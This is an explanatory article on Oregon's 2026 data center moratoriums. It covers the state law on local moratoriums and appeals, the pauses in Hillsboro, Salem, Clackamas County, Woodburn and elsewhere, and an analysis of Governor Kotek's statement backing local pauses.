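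To extend a moratorium on urban land, a local government must give the state 14 days' notice, hold another hearing and set an end date. It must also find that the problem still exists and that it is making reasonable progress toward solving it. It cannot use the extension to change the moratorium's terms. In *Thunderbird Hotels v. City of Portland* (2008), the Oregon Court of Appeals ruled that a city must repeat the full adoption procedure to amend a moratorium, according to Public.Law's *ORS 197.520*. The state Land Use Board of Appeals then held that Portland's attempt to amend and extend its moratorium at the same time was invalid.

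Hillsboro's council can impose a moratorium for up to 120 days and then extend it by up to six months. Bartholomew reported that an extension could add another 120 days, and that City Attorney Chad Jacobs had told councilors that state law limited moratoriums to 120 days. The City of Hillsboro announced the same day that an extension could last six months, and Salem's city attorney gave the same figure. The 120-day limit applies only to the initial period.

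Hillsboro later considered using the full period. Its council was due to vote on 17 November on an extension that could run to late May 2027, according to The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). Hood River, a small city on the Columbia River, had also renewed its pause by then, Walker reported in *Data center pause renewed*.

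### Challenges

Only the state Land Use Board of Appeals (LUBA), not the circuit courts, can review a moratorium. A local government, a state agency or anyone whose interests the moratorium substantially affects can petition for review. LUBA has accepted that a landowner qualifies if the moratorium prevents development that the zoning allows.

LUBA bases its review on the record of the local proceedings and accepts factual findings supported by substantial evidence. It does not review a moratorium for compliance with Oregon's statewide planning goals. But if the local government violated any of the statute's requirements, LUBA must invalidate the moratorium.

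Opponents of a moratorium have 21 days to appeal after the decision becomes final. In *Manning v. City of St. Paul* (1997), LUBA held that it could not strike down a moratorium's original adoption because nobody had appealed in that time. If Hillsboro's decision became final on the day of the vote, the period ended on 17 August. An extension opens a new appeal period, but only for the extension itself, so a challenger cannot then argue that the original moratorium lacked evidence.

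### Hillsboro's one-day notice

Hillsboro's council announced its meeting on a Sunday morning and voted on Monday, 27 July. That 24-hour notice met the requirement for public meetings, as Mike Rogoway, a business reporter for *The Oregonian*, explained in KLCC's *Just say no to data centers* (2026). The 45-day rule is separate and concerns notice to the state planning agency, so the council did not necessarily break it.

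Hillsboro had to notify the state by 12 June to comply with the 45-day rule. That was possible but left little time, because a city post dated 11 June listed the steps needed to start a moratorium among the subjects the council wanted staff to examine. Neither the city's announcement of the moratorium nor its published timeline gives the date of any notice to the state. If the city missed the deadline, LUBA could have overturned the moratorium in response to a timely petition.

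The 11 June post also shows that the public could have known a moratorium was possible more than six weeks before the vote. But Mayor Beach Pace said the city gave only a day's notice of the meeting so that technology companies would not rush to file applications, Bartholomew reported.

### Why applications filed before a pause can proceed

Pace's concern came from another part of Oregon land-use law, often called the goalpost rule. A city (ORS 227.178) or county (ORS 215.427) must judge an application by the standards in force when the applicant first submitted it. The rule also applies to an incomplete application if the applicant supplies the missing information within 180 days.

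The rule protects people who have spent money on plans that met the law at the time. It also gives developers a strong reason to file as soon as they expect a change, because an application costs little compared with a data center and preserves the chance to build under the old rules. Advance warning of a moratorium can therefore bring in the applications that the council wants to avoid. Companies had similarly rushed that spring to apply for exemptions before the state paused its tax break.

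Hillsboro's moratorium therefore exempts projects with applications already on file. Bartholomew said at least seven more data center sites were under construction or in permitting. Rogoway estimated that about 60 acres of planned data centers could go ahead, compared with roughly 440 acres already in use. He said a company with a permit is protected even if it has not started construction.

The developer Verrus filed plans for two buildings in Salem with a combined footprint of 600,000 square feet shortly before the city council was due to discuss a moratorium, according to w.media's *Verrus data center filing sidesteps land-sale block and looming moratorium* (2026). OPB (2026) reported that the council then voted unanimously to begin the process of adopting one. A council that starts the process in public, as Salem's did, gives other companies at least 45 days to file plans.

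Permanent zoning changes are no faster than a moratorium. They can require less notice to the state, 20 to 35 days before the first hearing, but Johnson and Huegel estimated that the whole process takes at least six months in Clackamas County. Applications filed during that time would be judged under the old rules. A moratorium prevents this if the council can justify it.

### The limits on the governor

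Kotek's office announced her support for local pauses on 7 August and wrote that "the state lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium". *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development* cites no law for this claim. It is largely right about the governor and her agencies but too broad for the state as a whole, because the Legislature can pass a statewide moratorium, just as it passed the pause on tax breaks in HB 4084. The announcement also mentions a "new statutory framework" that lawmakers could consider in 2027.

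The moratorium statute gives the governor no power to halt construction. It sets conditions for moratoriums adopted by cities, counties and special districts, and mentions state agencies only as recipients of notice and possible challengers. A 2009 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have applied the same conditions to moratoriums adopted by state agencies, but the current statute does not cover those.

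That bill would have restricted agencies, which suggests its drafters thought some of them might already have the power to stop development. However, an agency would still need another statute that grants this power, because Oregon's agencies have only the authority that the constitution or the Legislature gives them. Kotek's office has not identified a statute that would cover data centers across the state.

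A governor has much more control over land the state owns, because the state can decide what to do with its own property as long as it honors its contracts. A week before the August announcement, Kotek ended a contract to sell about 32 acres in southeast Salem for a data center. In September, she ordered agencies to pause requests for state land that they had not yet approved, including sales, leases and easements, according to *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land* from the Oregon Governor's Office.

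This power does not extend to private land. David Sykes, chair of the Morrow County commission, made that distinction in OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026), saying that the state could do what it wanted with its own land. Local officials expected the September order to have little effect on projects already planned near Boardman. A developer can also keep pursuing a local permit without the state's cooperation, as Verrus did when it filed an application in Salem after Kotek blocked the land sale.

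Kotek also paused environmental permits later in the fall, which is legally more difficult. The state issues these permits as a regulator, under statutes and rules that govern how it handles applications. An applicant could argue that the governor cannot suspend those rules for one industry without a change in the law.

The governor can also call the Legislature into special session, so Kotek could have asked for a statute before 2027, though lawmakers would still have had to pass it. When she endorsed a statewide moratorium in September, she asked them to adopt it in the 2027 session, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek pauses all consideration of state land for data centers* (2026).

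### Can a local pause last until the Legislature acts?

Kotek supported local moratoriums until lawmakers could consider a new framework. Her support did not change the time limits, and a single extension would not carry Hillsboro's moratorium through the 2027 session:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Hillsboro adopts its moratorium |
| 24 November 2026 | The first 120 days end |
| 24 March 2027 | A 120-day extension would end |
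| 24 May 2027 | A six-month extension would end |
| Late June 2027 | Latest likely end of the legislative session |

A 120-day extension would expire about three months before the session ends, and a six-month extension would expire about one month before. Companies could file under the city's existing rules in the meantime, and the goalpost rule would protect those applications even if lawmakers acted soon afterward.

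The gap could be longer, because new laws often take effect well after they pass. The tax break pause in HB 4084, for example, began more than two months after Kotek signed the bill. A 2027 law could take effect sooner if lawmakers declared an emergency.

Hillsboro could try to close the gap with a second extension. The statute limits each compelling need extension to six months but, unlike the rules for facility shortages, does not limit how many there can be. A full second extension would last until 24 November 2027. The city would again have to show that the problem remained and that it was making reasonable progress, which would be difficult if it were only waiting for the Legislature.

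Hillsboro can cite its own work program. Its council approved rules in October 2026 on where data centers can go, and the city plans design and development standards for winter and spring 2027. The City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro* explains that the city needs local studies first so that the standards can withstand legal challenges. The October rules reduce the risk if the moratorium lapses, because any new application would have to comply with them.

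Clackamas County would have had more trouble showing progress. Commissioner Diana Helm wanted a moratorium that lasted until lawmakers could take up the issue in 2027, according to *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026). But county staff could not start on new data center zoning until 2028 unless commissioners postponed another project.

On dates alone, a later start could have let the moratorium outlast the session. If the county had notified the state on 11 August, it could have held its final hearing on 25 September. A 120-day moratorium adopted that day would have ended on 23 January 2027, and one six-month extension would have taken it to 23 July, about a month after the session. But developers would have had more than six weeks to file applications before it began.

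## The local pauses in Hillsboro, Salem and Clackamas County

Hillsboro, Salem and Clackamas County all took up data center moratoriums within about two weeks in the summer of 2026. Hillsboro already had more data centers than any other Oregon city. Salem was reacting to a single $5 billion proposal, and Clackamas County had received no application. Of the three, only Hillsboro had a moratorium in force when Kotek endorsed local pauses on 7 August.

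Several other cities took measures between April and November, some binding and some symbolic. Local officials in Morrow and Umatilla counties, where Amazon has most of its Oregon data centers, wanted to keep approving projects.

### Hillsboro

By April, City Councilor Kipperlyn Sinclair and a group of residents were calling for a moratorium on all new data center development while the city studied the effects on the economy, energy supply and environment, according to Axios (2026). Opposition grew that spring as residents learned that technology companies had secured property tax breaks lasting decades.

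The Hillsboro council discussed data centers at three tense meetings in June. The first, on 2 June, lasted more than four hours, and a follow-up on 9 June lasted five. On 16 June, arguments over data centers and councilors' conduct led to calls for one councilor to be censured and to resign. Bartholomew (2026) reported in *Hillsboro mayor’s absence looms large in heated data center discussions* that Mayor Beach Pace had missed all three meetings.

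Part of the problem was that Hillsboro's development code had no separate category for data centers and treated them as "Industrial Services". On 9 June, councilors asked staff to look into a new category and definition, and additional standards for new buildings, according to the city's *June 9 Special Work Session on Data Centers* (2026).

Opponents argued that the industry used a lot of land for very few jobs. In July, the city of Hillsboro counted 23 data center sites covering 570 acres, Daily Tidings reported. Sixteen were built and seven were under construction or in permitting.

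*Data Centers*, by the local environmental group Tualatin Riverkeepers, compared a smaller figure, 429 acres, with the 284 jobs that 11 major operators reported for the 2025–26 tax year. That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the acreage covers all of Hillsboro's data centers while the job count covers only those 11 operators and leaves out construction workers and suppliers. The group's point about wages is harder to answer, because companies need to pay only 102% to 125% of the minimum wage to qualify for the tax breaks. City officials had said that data centers bring economic activity and support short-term and long-term jobs.

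Most of the people who testified on 27 July supported a moratorium. The Washington County Chamber of Commerce, the Westside Economic Alliance and three unions, representing electricians, carpenters and other workers, opposed it. The chamber wanted the city to finish its normal planning process first, consult the companies and others affected, and wait for the governor's advisory committee. The committee's report was not due until October, so waiting would have given companies at least two more months to file applications under the existing rules.

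The council voted unanimously for a 120-day moratorium on new and expanded data centers and on battery storage facilities. Existing data centers can keep operating, and projects with applications already on file can go ahead.

Clean energy advocates and a PGE representative asked the council to exclude battery facilities from the pause. These facilities store electricity and release it when demand is high or supply is short. Adam Capage of Renewable Northwest, an advocacy group, said they already supported reliable and affordable electric service in Hillsboro, Bartholomew reported.

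Councilors Cristian Salgado and Rob Harris agreed that battery storage differs from data centers, although the two often come together. They still voted to include storage in the pause because they thought the city needed to understand the effects of both before it wrote rules for them. Including storage has a drawback for a city worried about its electricity supply, since batteries are one way to reduce the strain data centers put on the grid.

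In its plan for the 120-day moratorium, Hillsboro wrote that it wanted to allow data and energy storage "in strategic ways" that would help the community and support employers offering industrial and other living-wage jobs. It did not intend the moratorium to lead to a complete ban. Before applying, developers would have to confirm that utilities could serve their project. For winter and spring 2027, the city also planned to revise its tax break policies and explore a program to help residents with utility bills. It moved staff from other projects to this work and warned that changes to its housing rules might take longer as a result.

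The council voted unanimously for the October zoning rules, which also set out how developers must seek approval. The Portland Focal reported that, as of 16 November, the council was due to vote the next day on extending the moratorium, which would otherwise expire a week later.

### Salem

Salem's dispute began with a $5 billion data center that Verrus, a California company, planned to build at the Mill Creek Corporate Center, an industrial area in the southeast of the city. The state owned part of the site and had a contract to sell it. The site's neighbors include the municipal airport, a correctional facility and warehouses. Verrus's chief executive, Nelson Abramson, said the company chose the location for its industrial zoning, the area's union workforce and its utility, PGE.

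Residents who had just learned of the plan expressed outrage, partly over secrecy, at a Salem city council meeting on 27 July, the same day Hillsboro adopted its moratorium. The council voted that night to explore a ban on nondisclosure agreements with data center companies, according to Salem Reporter's *Salem council votes to explore banning NDAs with data center companies*. Such agreements can prevent officials from telling the public about a project while they negotiate with its developer.

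#### Kotek cancels the land sale

Three days later, Kotek ordered the Department of Administrative Services, which manages state property, to end its contract to sell about 32 acres for the project. In *Governor Kotek Directs State to Withdraw Land for Proposed Salem Data Center*, published by the Oregon Governor's Office, she described the decision as part of her responsibility to ensure the state's actions "reflect Oregon's values and serve the public interest". She said she welcomed investment, including in technology, but that growth had to suit the community, its infrastructure and its natural resources.

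The announcement did not name a specific problem with Verrus's plans for water, power or jobs, or say what a data center would have to do to qualify for state land. It said Kotek acted "upon learning of the proposed development", which suggests the department had agreed to the sale without her knowing what the land was for.

The decision also came during Kotek's reelection campaign, two months after the issue of data centers helped defeat an incumbent Democratic senator. Dake (2026) reported in *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center* that it was unclear whether she could stop the project, or even whether her order fully canceled the land deal.

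#### The vote of 3 August

The city council held a special meeting on 3 August, where testimony overwhelmingly favored a moratorium. Councilors voted unanimously to begin the process of adopting one.

Some news reports wrongly said that Salem had already adopted a moratorium. Bartholomew wrote on 5 August that the city had passed one, and OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026) repeated this on 15 September. But News From The States described the August vote as a move toward a moratorium, and in early September Daily Tidings listed Salem among the places that had only started the process. The state's notice rule supports this account, because if Salem had notified the state on the day of the vote, it could not have held its final hearing before 17 September. The city was due to hold the first of three town halls on data centers on 15 September.

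A moratorium would not have stopped Verrus, because the company had already applied. Its site plan covers the project's first phase and leaves out the state's 32 acres, so the canceled sale may limit later phases more than the first. Abramson told OPB radio host Geoff Norcross that the company was going ahead and still hoped to find "a path forward" with Kotek's office (Frost, 2026, *Proposed data center in Salem stalled*).

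#### Verrus's case for the project

Abramson argued that Verrus's design avoids the problems people associate with data centers. Verrus plans to use batteries for backup power, whereas Amazon's data centers in eastern Oregon rely on diesel generators. Abramson said the batteries would also let the data center adjust to grid conditions and help hold down electricity rates. Verrus had supported PGE's rate increase for data centers, and under the POWER Act it would have to pay for the grid upgrades it needed.

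The company's claims about water are less convincing. Its cooling system mostly uses air and adds a fine spray of water on the hottest days. Abramson said the full campus would use about as much water in a year as three sit-down restaurants. He repeated the comparison when the interviewer cited a *Salem Reporter* estimate of 39 million gallons a year. For both figures to be right, each restaurant would have to use about 36,000 gallons a day, several times what an ordinary restaurant needs.

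The annual total also doesn't show peak use. By the same estimate, the data center would use up to 3 million gallons on the hottest days, when a city's other customers are also likely to need the most water. Abramson said Verrus was discussing binding limits with the water provider.

Verrus projected 75 to 100 permanent jobs and 1,000 construction jobs. That is at least $50 million of investment per permanent job, not counting the people a tenant would hire to run its servers. Abramson added that construction work can last for years, citing a union electrician who said about 100 electricians were still working at a finished data center in Prineville.

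Verrus also offered a binding community benefits agreement, under which it would pay for local improvements. Abramson believed this would be the first such agreement for an Oregon data center. The company had agreed to protect a grove of old oak trees, but the trees are on the state land that Kotek withdrew.

As of 11 August, Verrus expected the city's review to take a couple of months and hoped to open the data center within a few years. Abramson thought it unlikely that the company would abandon the project. The city declined to discuss the project publicly because it had to judge the application and did not want to appear biased.

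### Clackamas County

Clackamas County, southeast of Portland, had no data centers on the land it regulates. The only one that state and county officials knew of was on Siemens' campus in Wilsonville, a city that handles its own planning.

County commissioners were fairly open to the industry when they first discussed it on 7 July. "Well, we can and we should," Commissioner Diana Helm said of allowing data centers. She thought conditions in the commercial property market made it a good time to attract them. OPB (2026) reported that other commissioners were interested in the economic benefits but worried about noise, heat, water and power. Commissioner Martha Schrader was concerned that data centers would strain the grid and raise electricity rates.

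By 4 August, Helm wanted a countywide moratorium to last until lawmakers could address the issue in 2027. She said people who had worked in AI and data centers had called her and strongly recommended keeping data centers out of the county. Helm, whom the county had appointed in 2025, also faced an election in three months against R.W. Smith, an environmental consultant who had made opposition to data centers a priority. Commissioner Paul Savas, who supported acting quickly, was also seeking reelection.

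Savas said he would rather do something than "sit back and get an application that we're not prepared for". The county's code allows data centers in general industrial, light industrial and business park zones, and probably in several commercial zones. Where the code allows them outright, the county can review things such as building design, traffic circulation and landscaping, but has little basis for refusing the project.

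A moratorium would be most effective before any company applied, though the lack of applications also made it look unnecessary. Salem could not use one to stop Verrus because the company had filed first. Clackamas County could still act in time, but it would have difficulty justifying the measure because it had no particular project to cite as evidence of the public harm that state law requires.

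County staff recommended waiting. In a memo for the commissioners' 11 August meeting, Johnson and Huegel set out five options:

- change the zoning code to limit where data centers can go and reduce their effects on neighbors
- limit the county's tax breaks for data centers
- begin adopting a moratorium
- combine two or more of these measures
- make no changes until after the 2027 legislative session

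They preferred the last option, mainly because a moratorium or new zoning rules would displace other work. Much of the planning staff's work, including new housing standards, responded to state requirements. They also thought the normal review of an application would reveal any water shortage, because developers must submit statements from the local water provider.

The commissioners appear to have rejected this advice. By early September, Daily Tidings listed Clackamas County, Salem and Woodburn among the places that had started the moratorium process.

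### Other cities and counties

Hood River's council passed a resolution declaring a pause in April, before Hillsboro, which was widely reported to be the first Oregon city with a data center moratorium. Hood River's pause had little practical effect. According to Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development*, the council asked staff to draft a temporary halt to accepting, processing and approving data center applications, but a standard data center needs about 40 acres and no commercial or industrial parcel in the city could hold one.

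The council renewed the resolution in November, before it was due to expire at the end of the year. Walker called it "largely symbolic" in *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council*. Its original term was more than eight months, about twice the 120 days that state law initially allows for most moratoriums on urban land. This suggests that the council did not adopt the resolution under that law.

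La Pine, a city of about 3,200 people in central Oregon, stopped a project without a moratorium. The developer, Boxminer.io, wanted to buy 19.5 acres in an industrial park that Deschutes County owns jointly with private parties. On 27 May, after hours of testimony against the project, councilors voted unanimously not to pursue the sale.

Supporters had promoted the project as an $800 million investment with up to 200 full-time jobs, but the developer, Jeff Keller, later reduced the job estimate to 50 or 60. Baires (2026) reported in *A small Central Oregon town shoots down data center development* that city staff also found his revenue forecasts differed from their own by millions of dollars. Residents feared groundwater contamination and air pollution, and doubted that the rural grid could supply 20 megawatts, about 15 times what the households in a city of La Pine's size typically use.

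On 14 September, the city council in Woodburn, between Salem and Portland, unanimously adopted a binding moratorium. No company had applied to build there, but city officials said Verrus had been exploring a site. Verrus told OPB that it had looked at Woodburn and had no near-term plans to build.

Woodburn's main concern was water. City Manager Scott Derickson said a single data center could need more than the city was able to provide, and that the current water plan might not allow the city to allocate that much. This argument is more specific than Hillsboro's, which rests on the need for further study. Some residents wanted a permanent ban, but Councilor Mark Wilk was not sure the city had the power to impose one.

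Woodburn's later start also means its pause could last beyond the likely end of the legislative session. Its first 120 days end on 12 January 2027, and a full six-month extension would run until 12 July. Hillsboro's first extension could last only until late May.

Washington County declined to adopt a moratorium on 1 September, largely because it had little land available for data centers. Its rural zoning does not allow them, and the only eight parcels outside the cities that met the county's criteria were already developed. Some Oregon cities' codes also exclude data centers. Beaverton and Tigard, two Washington County cities where a large data center seemed unlikely, also decided against moratoriums.

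| Place | Date in 2026 | Measure | Length | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hood River | April | Largely symbolic pause on applications | To the end of 2026 | Renewed in November |
| La Pine | 27 May | Refusal to pursue a land sale | Not applicable | Project rejected |
| Hillsboro | 27 July | Moratorium on data centers and battery storage | 120 days | Extension vote due 17 November |
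| Salem | 3 August | Vote to begin adopting a moratorium | Not set | In process in early September |
| Clackamas County | August | Start of the moratorium process | Not set | In process in early September |
| Beaverton | By early September | Resolution supporting a ban | Not applicable | No formal moratorium |
| Tigard | By early September | Staff told to take no action | Not applicable | No moratorium |
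| Washington County | 1 September | Resolution acknowledging public concern | Not applicable | No moratorium, but may reconsider |
| Woodburn | 14 September | Moratorium on new applications | 120 days | In force until 12 January 2027 unless extended |

### Eastern Oregon's case for local choice

Morrow and Umatilla counties have more than 50 data centers between them. Amazon began building there about 15 years ago and was still expanding in September 2026, when the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality opened public comment on an air permit for another data center near Boardman.

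David Sykes, chair of the Morrow County commission, argued that counties should decide what happens on private land, which would let Hillsboro pause data center development while Morrow County continues it. He declined to say whether he supported more data centers, but said projects could continue if they went through the proper channels, OPB reported.

Other officials emphasized that data centers affect the two sides of the state differently. Senator Mike McLane, who represents several eastern and central counties, said people in Washington County might regard data centers as a nuisance but they were not one in Crook, Morrow or Umatilla counties, according to KTVZ. His argument has some force because data centers make up a much larger share of employment and local revenue in the east, which has fewer other large employers. In Hillsboro, they compete for scarce industrial land with manufacturers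 that could employ more people.

Some local officials also accepted the risk of air pollution because their towns' economies were growing for the first time in decades. OPB estimated that if power failed across the Lower Umatilla Basin for an hour, its 14 large data centers could produce as much pollution as 38,000 semi-trucks driving for that hour.

A county's decisions about data centers can harm people outside the county, which weakens the argument for local choice. Smoke from generators can drift across county lines, and Morrow and Umatilla counties share a groundwater basin. The tax exemptions also reduce the money available for schools elsewhere in Oregon. A county commission has good reason to consider the revenue it would gain, but less reason to consider losses elsewhere.

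People in eastern Oregon also disagreed among themselves. On 31 July, the advocacy group Oregon Rural Action said it would seek a moratorium on data center expansion in Morrow and Umatilla counties. In September, Jim Doherty, a Republican rancher and former Morrow County commissioner, spoke at a protest in Salem for a statewide moratorium. He worried that Amazon's water use would worsen nitrate contamination, and dismissed its community donations as small compared with its tax breaks.

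The strongest official protest came from Umatilla, where the city council declared an emergency on 20 October "due to the threat of widespread financial loss". Kotek had directed DEQ to pause certain data center permits through July 2027, and councilors said the pause could cost the city millions of dollars in tax revenue. They hoped the declaration would persuade Kotek to reverse her decision, win support from other towns with data centers or prepare the way for legal action, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026).

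City Manager Dave Stockdale argued that Umatilla should not have to lose investment, jobs or essential services before acting. If companies wait out the pause, the city will receive much of the revenue later, but if they build in another state, it may never receive it.

Few people attended the meeting. One resident supported the declaration and two raised concerns about data centers. One of the two, Mary Cahill, wondered whether Umatilla had become too dependent on the industry's money.

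## The governor's statement of 7 August and its reasoning

Kotek's statement of 7 August left the decision with cities and counties, as eastern Oregon's officials wanted, but she praised only those that adopted pauses. Her office published the statement as a release of three short paragraphs. Her reelection campaign published its own version the same day, with different arguments.

### What the release contains

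In the statement's first sentence, the Oregon Governor's Office wrote that Kotek supported "locally-set" moratoriums on "new data center development". The headline omits the word "local" and refers only to "moratoriums on data center development". Her office gave no minimum size and did not say whether expanding an existing data center counts as new development, so councils that wanted to follow her advice had to choose their own limits. Hillsboro's moratorium covers expansions. New York's, the only statewide moratorium adopted by then, applies to new data centers that use at least 20 megawatts, according to *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon* (Baumhardt, 2026).

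Kotek supported local pauses until the advisory committee's findings "can be reviewed" and a new legal framework "can be considered by the legislature next year", but she set no specific date. Read literally, her support would end even if the Legislature debated a bill and rejected it, which would leave cities with the rules they had before.

The reason the release gives for acting locally is that the state "lacks authority" to adopt a statewide moratorium. Kotek's office repeated the claim on 8 September but wrote that the state "currently lacks authority", which is more accurate because the Legislature could grant it.

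Kotek said data center corporations were "taking Oregon out to an expensive dinner" and leaving the environment, communities and people "to foot the bill". She said she had ended the use of state land for the Salem project because Oregon needed "more conversations about how to do this better", and that local governments that called for a pause were "doing the right thing".

The dinner metaphor is a variation on her remark of 2 July that Oregon should stop being "a cheap date", but it blames the companies for leaving without paying, rather than Oregon for asking too little. For the most part, though, the companies had taken exemptions that Oregon law offered and local officials approved.

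The statement's final paragraph repeats the committee's January assignment, including the goal of taking advantage of the economic opportunity data centers create. Kotek therefore presented the pause as a step toward building data centers on better terms. She was more explicit in a television interview that OPB quoted later that month. On whether Oregon should have more data center growth, she said, "I think we should over time."

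The statement created no rules and did not bind any city or county. Within a month, Washington County, Beaverton and Tigard had all decided against a formal moratorium. The statement also did not stop any pending projects, including Verrus's in Salem.

Kotek also took no side on a statewide moratorium. Four Democratic legislators had announced on 3 August that they would propose a three-year moratorium in the 2027 session, but her office's release did not mention it. Daily Tidings' *Oregon Governor Backs Local Data Center Pauses*, published the day after the release, reported that she had referred the question of a statewide ban to her advisory committee. The release contains no such referral, and the committee was not studying the question. Its co-chair, Margaret Hoffmann, had said that week that a moratorium "was not our charge", according to News From The States' *Kotek data center advisors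 say no moratoriums* (2026).

### The argument, step by step

Kotek did not set out a formal argument, but her statement implies one. Some of its steps are in the release, and others have to be added for the conclusion to follow:

| Step | Stated or inferred | Basis in the release |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers leave costs with residents, communities and the environment | Stated | Oregonians "foot the bill" |
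| Oregon has not settled the terms on which to accept them | Partly stated | The need for "more conversations", and the wait for the committee and the Legislature |
| Projects approved in the meantime would be hard to undo | Inferred | None |
| Waiting would cost Oregon less than approving projects now | Inferred | None |
| The state cannot impose a halt, but cities and counties can | Stated | The state "lacks authority"; Kotek supports "local communities taking action" |
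| Conclusion: cities and counties that pause are right to do so | Stated | They are "doing the right thing" |

#### Who pays

The property tax that data centers do not pay is the best evidence that Oregonians bear the cost, but neither Kotek's office nor her campaign mentioned it on 7 August. When lawmakers asked in September whether *The Oregonian*'s figure of at least $450 million a year was accurate, Chris Allanach, who leads the nonpartisan Legislative Revenue Office, said it was "pretty close," according to News From The States' *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026).

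The evidence on water is mixed. Google's data centers use nearly 40% of the water in The Dalles, News From The States reported. But members of Kotek's committee dismissed water as a concern on 4 August, because many data centers recycle their cooling water and use far less on average than most large irrigated farms. That comparison does not address the needs of a city with a small water supply, and the members did not discuss the nitrate problem in Morrow County.

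Some host communities say data centers have benefited them. Steve Forrester, Prineville's city manager, told the committee that unemployment there had reached 20% after the timber mills closed in the 1990s and fell to 6% after Meta began building in 2010. The two figures are many years apart, so they cannot show how much of the improvement was due to Meta. Officials from Umatilla County and Blue Mountain Community College said technology companies were hiring skilled-trades students before they finished their courses.

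Courtney Lee of Amazon Web Services told lawmakers at a hearing on 8 September that the company paid for electrical improvements to protect other customers from rate increases and had invested in solar and wind projects in the region, OPB reported. Lee also said Amazon ran its diesel generators for only about 12 hours a year, for testing and maintenance. Jim Doherty, the former Morrow County commissioner, believed it ran them far more.

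The evidence supports a narrower claim than Kotek's. Data centers impose some costs on people who had no say in approving them, especially through the tax system. Whether a host town is worse off overall depends on the town and the deal it made.

#### What Oregon does not know

Kotek's suggestion that Oregon was not ready to set terms was better supported. Her committee had struggled to get figures on tax savings, jobs and wages, and its members largely agreed that the state should require companies and local governments to disclose more. "You can't manage what you can't measure," Hoffmann said. Allanach told lawmakers that the state needed far more research before it could speak with authority on how it taxes data centers.

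A lack of information justifies a pause only if someone uses the time to gather it. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), a commentary the Washington think tank published ten days before Kotek's statement, argued that governments must spend a moratorium gathering data, improving transparency and bringing lawmakers, industry and residents together. Kotek partly met this test by tying her support to the committee's work. But she did not ask the cities and counties themselves for anything, such as local studies or public reporting.

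#### Why not wait without a pause?

Kotek's argument depends on approvals being hard to reverse, though she did not mention this. If Oregon could apply its 2027 rules to a data center approved in 2026, a city would gain little by refusing applications in the meantime.

The assumption is sound for land and taxes, because developers can build under the rules in force when they applied, and a tax exemption can last 15 years. But regulators can raise the electricity rates of a data center that is already running, as they did for PGE's customers in July. A pause therefore does more to protect farmland and tax revenue than household power bills.

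Clackamas County staff members Johnson and Huegel drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, advising commissioners to wait partly because new state rules might follow in 2027. Their memo of 11 August reviewed the state's actions on data centers but did not mention that the governor had endorsed local moratoriums four days earlier.

The disagreement is about what happens during the wait. Clackamas County had no applications, but companies were still looking for sites in Hillsboro, where several months without a pause could have led to several more data centers under the old rules.

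Kotek also left out the cost of waiting, which matters most to construction workers and to towns that rely on new projects. A company might build later on better terms or go to another state, and her statement does not help a council judge which is more likely.

#### Why only local pauses?

Most of the argument applies to the whole state. If Oregonians are paying for data centers and the state has not worked out fair terms, that is as much a reason to pause in Boardman as in Hillsboro. Kotek did not argue that a pause suits some places and not others. Only the state's lack of authority confines her conclusion to cities and counties. Her reasoning therefore leads toward a statewide moratorium as soon as the Legislature can adopt one, and she endorsed that a month later.

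The claim that only local governments could act was also too strong. The state had just withdrawn its land in Salem, as Kotek's own release reports. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had gone further that summer, imposing her state's one-year moratorium by executive order and pausing environmental permits for new data centers, as Willamette Week's *Big Contribution From Electrical Workers Puts Kotek in a Difficult Spot* (2026) pointed out on 11 August. Governors' powers differ from state to state, so Hochul's order does not prove that Kotek could have done the same. But Kotek took a similar step in October, which the industry criticized, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

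### The campaign's version

Kotek's campaign committee, Tina for Oregon, published *ICYMI* ("in case you missed it") the same day. It repeated the line about the expensive dinner and announced her support for local moratoriums in a single sentence. It did not mention the advisory committee, the 2027 session, the Salem land or any limit on the state's authority, so a voter who read only this version would not have learned that her support was temporary.

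Kotek's campaign wrote mostly about electricity and climate policy. Its communications director, Federico Araujo, said Kotek was committed to lower utility costs and to clean air and water. He said data centers had to pay their fair share, commit to clean energy and monitor their energy and water use. The campaign credited Kotek with championing the POWER Act and attacked her Republican opponent, state Senator Christine Drazan, for voting against it and for taking money from the oil industry.

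These arguments fit awkwardly with a moratorium. A company could meet Araujo's conditions, so they support regulation more than a halt. The campaign also wrote that the POWER Act was "ensuring" that data centers pay their fair share of energy costs. If so, Oregonians have already stopped paying for data centers' electricity, and the complaint that they are footing the bill must rest on something else. In August, however, the new rates applied only to PGE's customers, so the campaign's claim was not yet true in the rest of the state.

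Kotek probably emphasized electricity for tactical reasons. She and Drazan differed little on local pauses, since Drazan also thought communities should be able to turn data centers away, but Kotek could campaign against Drazan's recorded vote on the POWER Act.

### Objections

#### Companies may simply build elsewhere

If only some local governments paused data centers, projects could move to counties that wanted them. Morrow County was still open to data centers, and Amazon had bought more than 1,000 acres near Boardman earlier in the year, OPB reported. Projects that moved east could also claim larger tax exemptions, because the long-term rural program remained open.

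In Kotek's defense, Hillsboro's multi-tenant buildings and eastern Oregon's single-company campuses attract somewhat different business. A developer that wants a site in Hillsboro would probably wait out a 120-day pause rather than move 150 miles or more. ECOnorthwest also expected the fastest growth over the next few years to be in western Oregon, where the pauses were. This defense weakens the longer the pauses last.

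#### Local governments grant the tax breaks

Kotek was relying on local governments to pause data center projects, but those governments also approve most data center tax deals. Hillsboro and Washington County had approved 17 applications for exemptions that spring. A council is unlikely to pause a project if it wants the revenue or has already promised the owner an exemption.

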